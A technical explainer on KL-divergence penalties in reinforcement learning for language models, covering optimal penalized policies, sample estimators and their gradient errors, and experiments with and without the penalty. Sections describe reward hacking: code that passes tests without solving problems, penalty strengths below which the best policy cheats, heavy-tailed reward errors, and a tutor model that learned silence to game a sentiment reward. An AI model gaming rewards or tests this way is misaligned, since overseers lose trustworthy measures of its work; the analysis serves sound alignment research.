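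The smallest KL divergence needed to reach full accuracy depends on how often the reference model is right, not on how long its responses are. In principle, then, a model can learn long reasoning without moving far from its start, although the DAPO team dropped the penalty on the grounds that it can't. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a divergence of 13.8 nats is enough for the policy to solve it every time. Correct reasoning could be far rarer than that, but then the policy would almost never sample it, and reinforcement learning would have nothing to reinforce. A policy that has drifted by hundreds of nats has probably changed in many ways that accuracy alone did not require, such as in its wording and length.

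So if a run with a verifier and β = 0.001 scores clearly below a run with β = 0, the best policy under the objective can't explain the gap. The penalty would have to do the harm during training, for example by slowing learning, or because the network can't make the change that incurs a small penalty without also making changes that incur large ones.

The effect of a given β also depends on the reference's accuracy and the scale of the rewards. The best policy is correct 90 per cent of the time at β = 0.23 if the reference is correct 10 per cent of the time, and at β = 0.45 if the reference is correct half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target accuracy and working out β from it. The formula contains only the ratio of reward to β, so the Tulu team's β of 0.7 with a reward of 10 is equivalent to 0.07 with a reward of 1. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which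 is at most 0.5 for rewards of 0 or 1, so the gap between right and wrong becomes at least 2. A β of 0.04 in GRPO is therefore roughly as strong as 0.02 or less with unscaled rewards.

### What separates a tiny β from zero

If only accuracy mattered, setting β to zero instead of 0.001 would do no harm. The objectives with and without the penalty differ in how they rank policies that are already correct.

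Suppose the reference solves a problem by algebra in 15 per cent of its responses and by enumerating cases in 5 per cent, and fails in the rest. Reweighting multiplies the probability of both kinds of solution by the same factor, so at any positive β the best policy uses algebra three times as often as enumeration. As β shrinks towards zero, that policy approaches 75 per cent algebra and 25 per cent enumeration. This limit is the reference conditioned on being correct, and Dymetman proves that it is the closest fully correct policy to the reference. At β = 0 exactly, the preference for this policy disappears, because a policy that always uses algebra, one that always uses enumeration, one that repeats a single memorized solution, and any mixture of them all score 1.

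The path of training then determines which of them the model ends up with. If a policy gives each method a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the exact gradient raises a correct method's score in proportion to its current probability times the remaining error rate. In the example, algebra's score rises at a rate of 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and enumeration's at 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The more common method's lead grows, which makes its score rise faster still. Sampling adds randomness, because a method that doesn't appear in a batch gets no direct reward.

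*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency to maximizing average reward. On that view, the KL penalty only counteracts the collapse and needs careful tuning to prevent it. The paper instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward each time they occur. Lambert stresses a milder form of path dependence: the model learns from its own samples, so training favours solutions close to the starting policy even without a penalty.

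In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the contrast for a simplified model that picks a reasoning strategy and then an answer. They let training converge at a fixed β, then let β shrink to zero. On each training problem, the resulting policy uses only the strategies that work there, in the same proportions as the reference policy. They state that without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

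The limiting policy preserves the proportions among the surviving strategies, but on a new problem, only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems survive. Suppose a new problem is equally similar to three training problems, and enumeration works on all three but algebra works on only two. The limiting policy then keeps enumeration and drops algebra, even if only algebra can solve the new problem. Training with a vanishing penalty can therefore make a model completely forget a skill it needs.

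The proof assumes that strategy and answer scores are linear in fixed features, that the training prompts have orthogonal feature vectors, and that training follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps for unlimited time. Cheng and colleagues say orthogonality can be relaxed to linear independence. A transformer trained for a few hundred noisy steps is far from meeting the other assumptions.

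Another problem is that the preference is weak. At β = 0.001, the 75/25 mixture scores higher on the objective than pure algebra because it is 1.61 nats from the reference and pure algebra is 1.90, a difference worth 0.0003 points of reward. If pure algebra were easier for the network to execute, and so gave just 4 more correct responses per 10,000, dropping enumeration altogether would score higher.

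Dymetman works through an example in which this happens. The policy writes three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence earns 1 if its first and last symbols match. The reference succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Each choice depends only on the previous symbol, so the policy has no access to the first symbol when it writes the last. One reliable way to succeed is to write the same symbol three times.

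At β = 0.5, the trained policy still spread its probability over about 19 of the 27 possible sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97 per cent on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on a single sequence. The ideal distribution, which is the reference conditioned on success, puts about half its probability on the six correct sequences that the policy had almost stopped producing. Dymetman also tried a policy with enough memory to represent the ideal distribution. That policy also collapsed when β was small and training started from the reference, but starting from a solution found at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

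Large language models are far more flexible than this toy model, and Dymetman presents collapse at small β as a qualitative prediction. Even so, the uniqueness result guarantees only that the best policy under a penalty of 0.001 is diverse. The pull towards that policy may be too weak to have a noticeable effect in a real training run, so measurements are needed to determine whether models trained with the penalty keep more variety.

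### A verifier that rewards a cheat

The same formula applies when the verifier makes mistakes, with "rewarded" in place of "correct". Suppose the reference solves a programming problem honestly in 20 per cent of its responses, and once in a million it writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Both receive a reward of 1. At any positive β, the best policy keeps honest solutions 200,000 times as common as the cheat. The cheat's probability can rise at most fivefold, to one in 200,000, as the failed attempts disappear. At β = 0 the objective does not preserve this ratio, and a policy that always cheats scores as well as one that always solves the problem honestly. The rich-get-richer effect would favour the honest solutions, but a short cheat that works on many problems may be easier for a network to learn, which the calculation leaves out.

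The protection depends on cheating and honest solutions earning exactly the same reward. If cheating solutions get an extra 0.02 points for good formatting, their probability relative to honest ones grows by a factor of e^(0.02/β). At β = 0.04 that factor is about 1.6, which hardly matters. At β = 0.001 it is e^20, or about 485 million, and the best policy cheats almost every time.

A harder case is a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, perhaps because the stored answer is wrong or a test is broken, so that only the cheat is rewarded. Making the cheat certain adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence and raises the reward by 1 point. The penalty outweighs that gain only if β is above 1/13.8, or about 0.07. Below this threshold, the best policy cheats more than half the time.

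| β | Probability of a rewarded response if the reference gives one 20% of the time | Same, if the reference gives one once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | Over 99.99% | 62% |
| 0.04 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

The usual values of β in reasoning recipes, 0.04, 0.001 and zero, are all below this threshold. The Tulu team's 70-billion-parameter run used the equivalent of 0.07, which is almost exactly at the threshold. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the threshold would be about twice as high, or higher. A team that dropped a β of 0.001 therefore gave up next to no protection against this kind of cheat, at least for the best policy.

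At β = 0.1, the penalty leaves accuracy on the easier problem almost unchanged and holds the cheat to about 2 per cent. But the formula contains only the reward and the reference probability, so an honest solution that the reference finds once in a million attempts would also stay at about 2 per cent. Raising β to block rare cheats therefore suppresses equally rare honest solutions to exactly the same extent, and turning rare successes into reliable ones is a large part of why people train reasoning models this way.

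Reversing the order of the two policies in the divergence would not help here. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses this reversed penalty, which averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's, and shows that all strategies except the best-rewarded one together keep a share of at most β divided by the reward gap. When only the cheat earns a reward, that gap is 1. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would therefore cheat at least 90 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent with the usual order. The reversed penalty gives little weight to behaviour that is rare in the reference, even when the policy has made it common.

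This analysis describes the best policy, which a finite run may never approach. Cheng and colleagues' training runs lasted 200 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses to each, or about 1.6 million responses. If a cheat had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response to any prompt, it would probably appear once or twice. If it worked on only one of their 48,000 problems, it would almost certainly never appear, because the model would answer that problem only about 34 times. When only one of 16 responses succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, and the update can affect other prompts through shared parameters. A short run with β = 0 may therefore never discover a cheat that a long run with β = 0.001 might adopt completely.

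### Errors without an upper limit

The cheat in these examples can earn at most 1 point. Learned reward models have no such cap, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can make a KL penalty fail completely. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error. The penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed among the reference's responses, meaning that the probability of the error exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then combine an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference, but have no more true quality than the reference.

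The proof uses a policy that makes huge errors slightly more common. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their frequency to 1 per cent adds more than 10 points to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Errors above a million occur once in 10^18 responses. Raising their frequency to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10 points, but requires only 0.0003 nats. The same gain therefore requires less divergence when it comes from larger errors. This does not hold for a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t). Putting 1 per cent of responses above 1,000 would then require about 10 nats, and using larger errors would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

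Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out this failure. A verifier that gives 0 or 1 is bounded, so on this point it is safer than a learned reward model. The learned models they tested didn't look heavy-tailed either. Rewards from Starling 7B on 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. An adversarial search found higher-scoring text, but using it in 1 per cent of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by about 0.02 points. They also note that other policies score as highly as the bad ones, so training may not find the bad ones. However, bounding the reward can cause other errors when the true stakes vary widely, as they would for a trading agent whose rare large losses matter most.

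A second theorem is more reassuring. If error and quality are both light-tailed, the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as β shrinks. This result depends heavily on independence. If mediocre responses have large random errors and excellent ones have none, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses with lucky errors. A verifier's errors are not independent of quality, because it can wrongly accept only a wrong answer and wrongly reject only a right one. So neither theorem settles the case of verifiable rewards, where the outcome depends on how rare the cheat is and how large β is.

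### The choice of distance

One response to the rare cheat is to keep the penalty but measure distance differently. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that designers choose a reward because it tracks their real goal under familiar behaviour. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over what the reference policy does. Reward hacking, in their definition, means that optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference. They then prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

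true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference. The χ² divergence is the average ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference's, minus 1, where the average is taken over responses sampled from the new policy. KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the same responses. If a response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference and becomes certain under the new policy, KL is 13.8, while χ² is about a million and its square root is about 1,000.

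The difference matters for a problem on which only the cheat earns a reward. If the training objective subtracts λ√χ² instead of the KL penalty, any λ above 0.001 keeps the cheat exactly as rare as it was. With KL, β must exceed 0.07 just to keep the cheat below half of the answers. On a problem that the reference solves 20 per cent of the time, √χ² for full accuracy is only 2, so a λ of 0.001 subtracts only 0.002 points. But χ², like KL, depends on how rare a solution is and not on whether it is honest, so it would also keep any honest solution as rare as the cheat from becoming more common.

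The theorem gives a way to avoid falling below the reference but doesn't guarantee improving on it. The recommended λ depends on r, and therefore on a true reward that designers usually can't measure directly. Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment used a large reward model as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had. The reference scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best χ² penalty to 16.9, so with a learned reward, using a penalty mattered far more than the choice between the two.

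They also argue for comparing the situations that two policies reach, not only their actions in each situation. In a simulator of insulin dosing, the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the reference by giving slightly less insulin at every step and still take patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions, even with the best coefficient, did not improve on the reference policy, but penalizing differences in the situations reached did. The two approaches coincide for a language model that writes one response to one prompt, but they differ for agents that act over many turns, because small early changes can lead to situations that the reference would rarely have met.

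### A reference that imitates someone else

The protection a penalty gives also depends on how good its reference is. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference that predicts the actions of trusted people, which is roughly what a language model trained on human text does. A policy can stay close to this predictor and still behave very differently from the people. For example, if the people never take some action but the predictor gives it a probability of 1 per cent, a policy that copies the predictor has zero KL divergence from the predictor and infinite KL divergence from the people.

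Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with short programs. For each hypothesis, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. Both fit the past data equally well, so the predictor can't rule out the second. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−20), or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. A policy can then adopt the reward-seeking behaviour with a total KL divergence from the predictor of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues. More training data reduce the problem very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

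To test part of this, Cohen and colleagues had the open model Mixtral play a teacher who earned reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. They first tried a constant KL coefficient, as most recipes use, but couldn't find a workable value. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a good strategy, or the policy never learned one. They switched to a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used most of its budget early in the conversation to establish the silence, and continuing it then added almost no KL. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's transcripts over the 10-nat policy's 85 per cent of the time, and over the 20-nat policy's 89 per cent of the time.

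They advise practitioners to watch a response's total divergence rather than its average per token. A divergence of 20 nats over a 10,000-token response averages 0.002 nats per token, which would look like almost no change.

Cohen and colleagues accept the objection that no language model is an ideal Bayesian predictor. They add that silence was a simple policy in their experiment, but not for the reason in their theorem, where policies are simple because they pursue reward, so the experiment supports only part of the argument. They do not conclude that KL is the wrong distance, and they show that limiting total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, would be worse. Under that limit, only actions that maximize the faulty reward gain probability, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. With KL, anything the reference would never do stays impossible.

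They propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators assigns to it, and asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. With high probability, any policy within a given KL limit of this imitator is within the same limit of the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues had no tractable version to test, and they expect that such a strict limit could also hold back abilities beyond the human level.

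## Whether the penalty in the code was the intended one

The formula for the best penalized policy describes a real training run only if the run follows the gradient of the penalized objective. GRPO, as DeepSeekMath defined it, does not follow that gradient. Its objective contains the intended divergence, but the code estimates that divergence from sampled tokens and then differentiates the estimate, which gives the gradient of a different penalty.

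### Estimating the divergence from samples

An exact KL divergence requires the probability of every possible response under both policies, so trainers estimate it from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. For a sampled token, let δ be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Three estimators are common:

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

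If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, δ is 0.5, k1 is 0.69, k2 is 0.24 and k3 is 0.19. If the policy gives the token probability 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, δ is 500, k1 is −6.2, k2 is 19.3 and k3 is about 493.

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of the divergence, so it is right on average, but single values are noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that such an estimate can even come out negative, which a true divergence never is. k3 adds the term δ − 1, which averages zero over fresh samples and cancels much of the noise when the two policies are close. Suppose the policy picks between two tokens with equal probability and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The k1 values are 0.69 and −0.41, and the k3 values are 0.19 and 0.09. Both pairs average 0.14 nats, the true divergence.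 k2 averages 0.16, which is slightly too high.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, presented k2 and k3 as ways to measure the divergence. For two normal distributions with unit variance and means 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of a single k1 value is 20 times the divergence, and that of a single k3 value is about 1.4 times. With means 3 apart, the divergence is 4.5 nats and k3 is noisier, with a standard deviation of about 90 compared with 3 for k1. Cursor chose k1 for its coding agent for this reason, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

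k3 is also unbiased only for tokens that come from the policy it scores, as PyTorch warns in the documentation of its reinforcement learning library.

### In the reward or in the loss

Most PPO recipes put the KL penalty in the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss, and the two can differ by a single line of code. When the penalty is in the reward, the program treats the KL estimate as a fixed number, and the update makes tokens with a large penalty less likely, but when the penalty is in the loss, the program differentiates the estimate.

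The divergence depends on the policy in two ways. Changing the policy changes the log ratio at each token, and it also changes how often each token comes up. Let s be the gradient of log π for the sampled token, the direction in which its log-probability rises fastest. For an estimate k averaged over fresh samples, the full gradient is

E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · s ]

A penalty in the loss contributes only E[ ∇k ] to the gradient, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through token sampling, while a penalty in the reward contributes only E[ k · s ].

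For k1, the half that the reward leaves out happens to be zero. The reference is fixed, so ∇k1 = s, and s averages zero because the probabilities always sum to 1: Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0. The true gradient of the divergence is therefore E[ k1 · s ], which is exactly what k1 in the reward provides. In the loss, the three estimators give:

- k1: E[ s ] = 0
- k2: E[ k1 · s ], the true gradient of KL( π ‖ π_ref )
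- k3: E[ (1 − δ) · s ], the gradient of KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The k3 result follows from π · δ = π_ref, which makes averaging δ · s over the policy's tokens the same as averaging s over the reference's tokens. Most papers call KL( π ‖ π_ref ) the reverse KL and KL( π_ref ‖ π ) the forward KL. GRPO's formula specifies the reverse KL, but its average gradient is that of the forward KL. k2 gives the correct gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the reverse KL.

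Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found losses of this kind in the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct, and in the pseudocode of several papers. They call k3's restraint "completely incidental" because it comes entirely from the optional noise-reducing term, δ − 1. Multiplying that term by λ leaves the measurement unbiased for every λ but makes the strength of the restraint proportional to λ. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, reached the same three gradients and proved that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent on fresh samples. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) still maintained that nearly every GRPO implementation gets this wrong.

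### What each version does to the model

k1 in the loss lowers the probability of every sampled token, whatever the reference thinks of it. These pushes cancel on average and leave only noise. k2 lowers tokens that the policy uses more than the reference does and raises tokens that it uses less, with a force that grows with the log ratio. k3 trains the policy to imitate the reference, and its average gradient is that of fine-tuning on next tokens written by the reference. It mostly resists the loss of things the reference would write, and only weakly resists the adoption of new ones.

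The table gives the coefficient of s for a single sampled token, before multiplication by β. A positive coefficient lowers the token's probability, and a negative one raises it.

| Probability under the policy | Under the reference | k1 in the loss | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 | 6.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | −6.2 | −499 |

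The middle row is a token that the policy has recently taken up and the reference would hardly ever write. A guard against reward hacking should be strongest here, but k3's push against such a token can never exceed 1. At β = 0.04 it adds at most 0.04, next to advantages that are often around 1 in size. In the bottom row, the push is rare but very large. The policy samples such a token once in a thousand times, and k3 then delivers a push of 499, or about 20 after multiplying by 0.04, although the average over many samples is moderate. Liu, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of k3's push equals a χ² divergence between the reference and the policy, which can be infinite.

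The forward KL also has a different best policy, which Tang and Munos give as β π_ref / (λ − r), where λ is now a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a prompt that the reference answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.04, the best policy is almost never wrong under the intended penalty but is wrong about 3 per cent of the time under the forward KL. The forward KL, which is the reversed penalty, also offers little protection against a rare cheat.

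This comparison treats a whole response as one choice. In GRPO, the k3 term instead compares the two policies' next-token probabilities at each token of a response sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos note that the gradient of this term is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. Even k2, applied token by token, gives only part of the whole-response gradient, because it omits the effect of early tokens on later ones. If the policy opens with a phrase that leads into a passage with very low probability under the reference, a token-level loss penalizes the passage but not the choice of opening. k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent when both use the log ratio of the full response.

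k3 in the reward is worse than k3 in the loss. In the bottom row of the table, the policy uses the token far too little, yet k3 charges it 493. Subtracting that from the reward makes the token rarer still, so the penalty drives the policy away from the reference. Close to the reference, the error almost cancels the intended pull. In the example of two equally likely tokens, the true gradient with respect to the log-odds of the first token is 0.27, and k3 in the reward gives 0.02.

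### Data from an older policy

GRPO's KL term has another fault when the trainer takes several steps on one batch. An older policy, π_old, generated the tokens, so their frequencies no longer match the current policy. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by an importance weight, w = π / π_old. A token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02 since it was sampled therefore counts double. GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the KL term. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the omission and proposed w · k3 as the corrected term.

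The weight also repairs the gradient, provided the program differentiates it along with k3. Since ∇w = w · s, the product rule gives

∇( w · k3 ) = w · k3 · s + w · (1 − δ) · s = w · k1 · s

The last step uses k3 + 1 − δ = −log δ = k1. Averaged over tokens sampled from the old policy, the result is the intended reverse-KL gradient at each token. This also holds on fresh data, where w equals 1 but still has a gradient. If a program replaces w with the constant 1, it gets the forward-KL gradient again. DeepSeekMath took one step per batch, so stale data did not affect its penalty, but the penalty still had the gradient of the forward KL instead of the reverse KL.

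Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive matching losses for both directions of the KL in a framework called RPG. They also show that k3 estimates an "unnormalized" KL, which adds a correction for distributions whose total mass is not 1. The correction is zero for ordinary probabilities. Their method, which scored up to six points above DAPO on AIME, measures distance from a reference that it updates during training. They treat the direction of the KL as a design choice, provided the loss matches it. Tang and Munos, writing at about the same time, call the k3 loss a bug. The two positions are compatible, since a team may reasonably choose the forward KL, but a team that writes the reverse KL in its paper and trains on the forward KL has not chosen it deliberately.

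Liu, Liu and colleagues correct the fault differently. They convert the penalty into the multiplier it applies to s, which is k1 for a k2 loss and 1 − δ for a k3 loss. They then give that multiplier the same importance weight and clipping as the reward, either by subtracting it from the reward before clipping or by clipping it separately. This fixes the weighting for k3, but k3 keeps its forward direction, so they recommend k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss.

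DeepSeek adopted the weighted k3 in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), replacing the term its own researchers had introduced. The new term multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's. According to DeepSeek, the earlier version caused very large, noisy updates on tokens that had become unlikely under the policy but were still likely under the reference. For example, if a token had probability 0.01 when sampled and now has 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, the old term multiplies s by −499, and the new one multiplies it by 0.1 × −6.2, or −0.62. Even with the corrected estimator, DeepSeek reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in some domains, such as mathematics. A faulty gradient therefore can't be the only reason groups found the penalty unhelpful there.

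Another remedy is to compute the divergence at each position over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities then appear in the formula, so the gradient includes the effect of sampling the next token. Zang, in a note on GRPO, argues that moving the penalty from the reward to the loss requires this calculation when the data come from an older policy. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses it to train a model towards a version of itself, and reports that it controlled the KL better than sampled tokens did. The gradient still omits each token's effect on later tokens, but a refinement that includes this effect brought no measurable gain.

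### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation σ, but leaves the KL term as it is. Leaving clipping aside, the objective for one prompt is

(r − mean) / σ − β · KL = (1/σ) · [ r − mean − βσ · KL ]

On the scale of the original rewards, the coefficient is therefore βσ, which varies between prompts and over the course of training. With rewards of 0 and 1, a β of 0.04 gives an effective coefficient of at most 0.02. If only one of 16 responses is correct, σ is 0.24 and the effective coefficient is just under 0.01.

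The effect is far larger when every response is correct and the rewards differ only in a small bonus. If half the responses earn 1.00 and half earn 1.01, σ is 0.005 and a β of 0.04 acts like one of 0.0002. The advantages are still +1 and −1, as they would be for right and wrong answers. The Composer 2 team stopped dividing by σ because the division inflated such small differences in behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.2 also subtracts the mean without dividing by σ.

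Adding the penalty to the reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation creates a different distortion. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the only differences come from the penalty, and the division cancels β. A coefficient of 0.001 then has the same effect on that group as a coefficient of 1. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend combining reward and penalty before normalizing, to preserve the balance that β sets between them, and this works when the rewards vary.

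### Experiments with the estimators

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems and plotted reward against distance from the reference. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves. With k1 in the loss, which applies no penalty on average, the model moved further from the reference to reach the same reward. They suggest that the two directions of the KL barely differ while the policy is close to the reference, but might differ more in long runs. To test larger distances, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL alone. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

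*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β between 0.05 and 1. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. k1 in the loss made some runs unstable, although Liu, Liu and colleagues had found it nearly indistinguishable from no penalty in a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward were both stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen was about 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions. For Llama, it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science.

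They attribute k1's advantage to its correct gradient, and one further test supports them. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss restores the missing half of its gradient, and this version also beat k3 in the loss alone. However, the same β may not restrain the policy equally in each case. The forward KL from the reference stayed lower with k3 in the loss, so by that measure the k1 runs had moved further. Smaller β also gave better scores for both estimators. Some of k1's advantage may therefore come from restraining the policy less. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing at equal distance, and they found little difference at small distances.

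The best estimator may also depend on the kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested all three estimators in the loss on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right, and found that training was stable only with k2.

These results limit what a comparison with β = 0 can show. If a GRPO run with k3 in the loss does worse than a run without it, that particular term did harm. The cause could be large updates from rare tokens, the pull towards imitating the reference, or missing importance weights on older data, and none of these is an effect of staying close to the reference as the objective defines it. Similarly, if adding k1 to the loss changes nothing, the experiment has tested only the effect of adding noise to the gradient. To show that staying close to the reference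 does harm, a group would need to use a correct gradient and report the estimator, its placement and the normalization along with β.

Shah and colleagues come closest to such a test, and correcting the gradient did not make a strong penalty beneficial. With k1 in the reward, raising β still lowered scores, and in a separate experiment with β = 0.1 on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best. But when the trainer learned from data several updates old, both k1 in the reward and the faulty k3 in the loss, with β = 0.005, kept training stable where runs without a penalty became unstable. Their tests on fresh data used coefficients at least 50 times R1's 0.001, so they are weak evidence about whether a correct penalty that small hurts performance.

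## Comparisons of training with and without the penalty

Several groups have trained the same model with and without a KL penalty, and their results conflict. In two comparisons from the first half of 2025, the runs without the penalty (β = 0) scored higher. In two others, from 2025 and 2026, the runs without it collapsed or stalled. Other groups kept the penalty but let the reference model change during training, or added a penalty only after scores had begun to fall.

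### Higher scores at β = 0

Hu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero with the KL penalty in the loss, with it in the reward, and without it. They compared the runs by response length and by average accuracy on AIME 2024, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The run without the penalty scored highest, and its responses grew the most. An earlier trial had a similar result for a Llama 3.1 chat model with some training in long reasoning, although it also varied how PPO spreads credit over the tokens of a response. The Llama result suggests that the finding is not confined to Qwen models.

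The paragraph describing the 7-billion-parameter comparison gives no value for β. For a 10,000-token response that differs from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token, a penalty in the reward with β = 0.01 would cancel the full reward for a correct answer, whereas β = 0.0001 would subtract a hundredth of a point. A strong penalty would probably hold back learning, so the result applies to the weak penalties in later recipes only if Hu and colleagues used a similarly small coefficient.

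He et al. ran a better-controlled test, training in stages that each allowed longer responses than the last. The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, also served as the reference in the first stage, which used β = 0.001. They then continued from the same checkpoint twice, once with β = 0.001 and once with β = 0. Both runs allowed 16,000 tokens, used 256 problems per batch with 16 responses to each, and included the entropy term that switched on when entropy fell below 0.2. With the penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference quickly fell towards zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 barely improved once the two models were similar.

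The size of this effect is puzzling. At β = 0.001, the best penalized policy gives up practically no accuracy, and a policy 10 nats from its reference would lose only 0.01 points of reward. Returning to a weaker model would therefore gain almost nothing under the objective, so the cause must lie in how training proceeded. The estimator may be one cause. The run used k3 in the loss and made two updates per batch, which can produce rare but very large pushes towards the reference. The change of stage may also have contributed. In the other runs, the model learned in the first stage to write shorter answers that fit the length limit, and the second stage let answers grow again. Some of what the policy had learned in the first stage may then have stopped earning extra reward, leaving less to counter the penalty's pull towards the reference.

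Their result is good evidence against keeping this penalty when a run enters a new stage with an old reference model. It is weaker evidence against a penalty that has a correct gradient or is measured from a newer checkpoint.

### Collapse and stalling at β = 0

By contrast, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* that training easily collapsed without the KL penalty (β = 0) but did not collapse with a small one (β = 0.0001). They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and video as input, to answer questions about filmed rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far apart two objects are. They used GRPO with 14 responses per question. A program scored the answers against 3D scans, and when they prompted the model to show its reasoning, a response also earned a point for the right format.

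Liao and colleagues illustrate the collapse with the format reward, so their comparison shows that the unpenalized policy lost the basic skill of following the required format, but it doesn't show how accuracy would have differed in a stable run. They suggest that the nature of spatial questions may have caused the collapse. The learning rate is another possible cause. It was 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate Hu and colleagues used, although Liao and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices and usually calls for a higher rate.

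Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, found a less dramatic failure. Working at JPMorganChase, they trained models to answer questions by querying a database, with up to eight turns to run queries, inspect columns or search for values. They compared two runs of Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google. One run kept β at 0 throughout, while the other used 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and 0 after that.

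In the run without the penalty (β = 0), the policy's entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. In the run with the penalty, entropy fell only to 0.20, and the model was still learning after step 100. Its final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher when each model wrote its most probable answer. That is about 32 more correct answers on a test of 1,534 questions. Because the sampling error of each score is about 1.2 points, the entropy curves are more convincing than the difference in accuracy. Both runs used DAPO's raised clipping limit, which is meant to prevent entropy collapse but did not prevent it in the run without the penalty.

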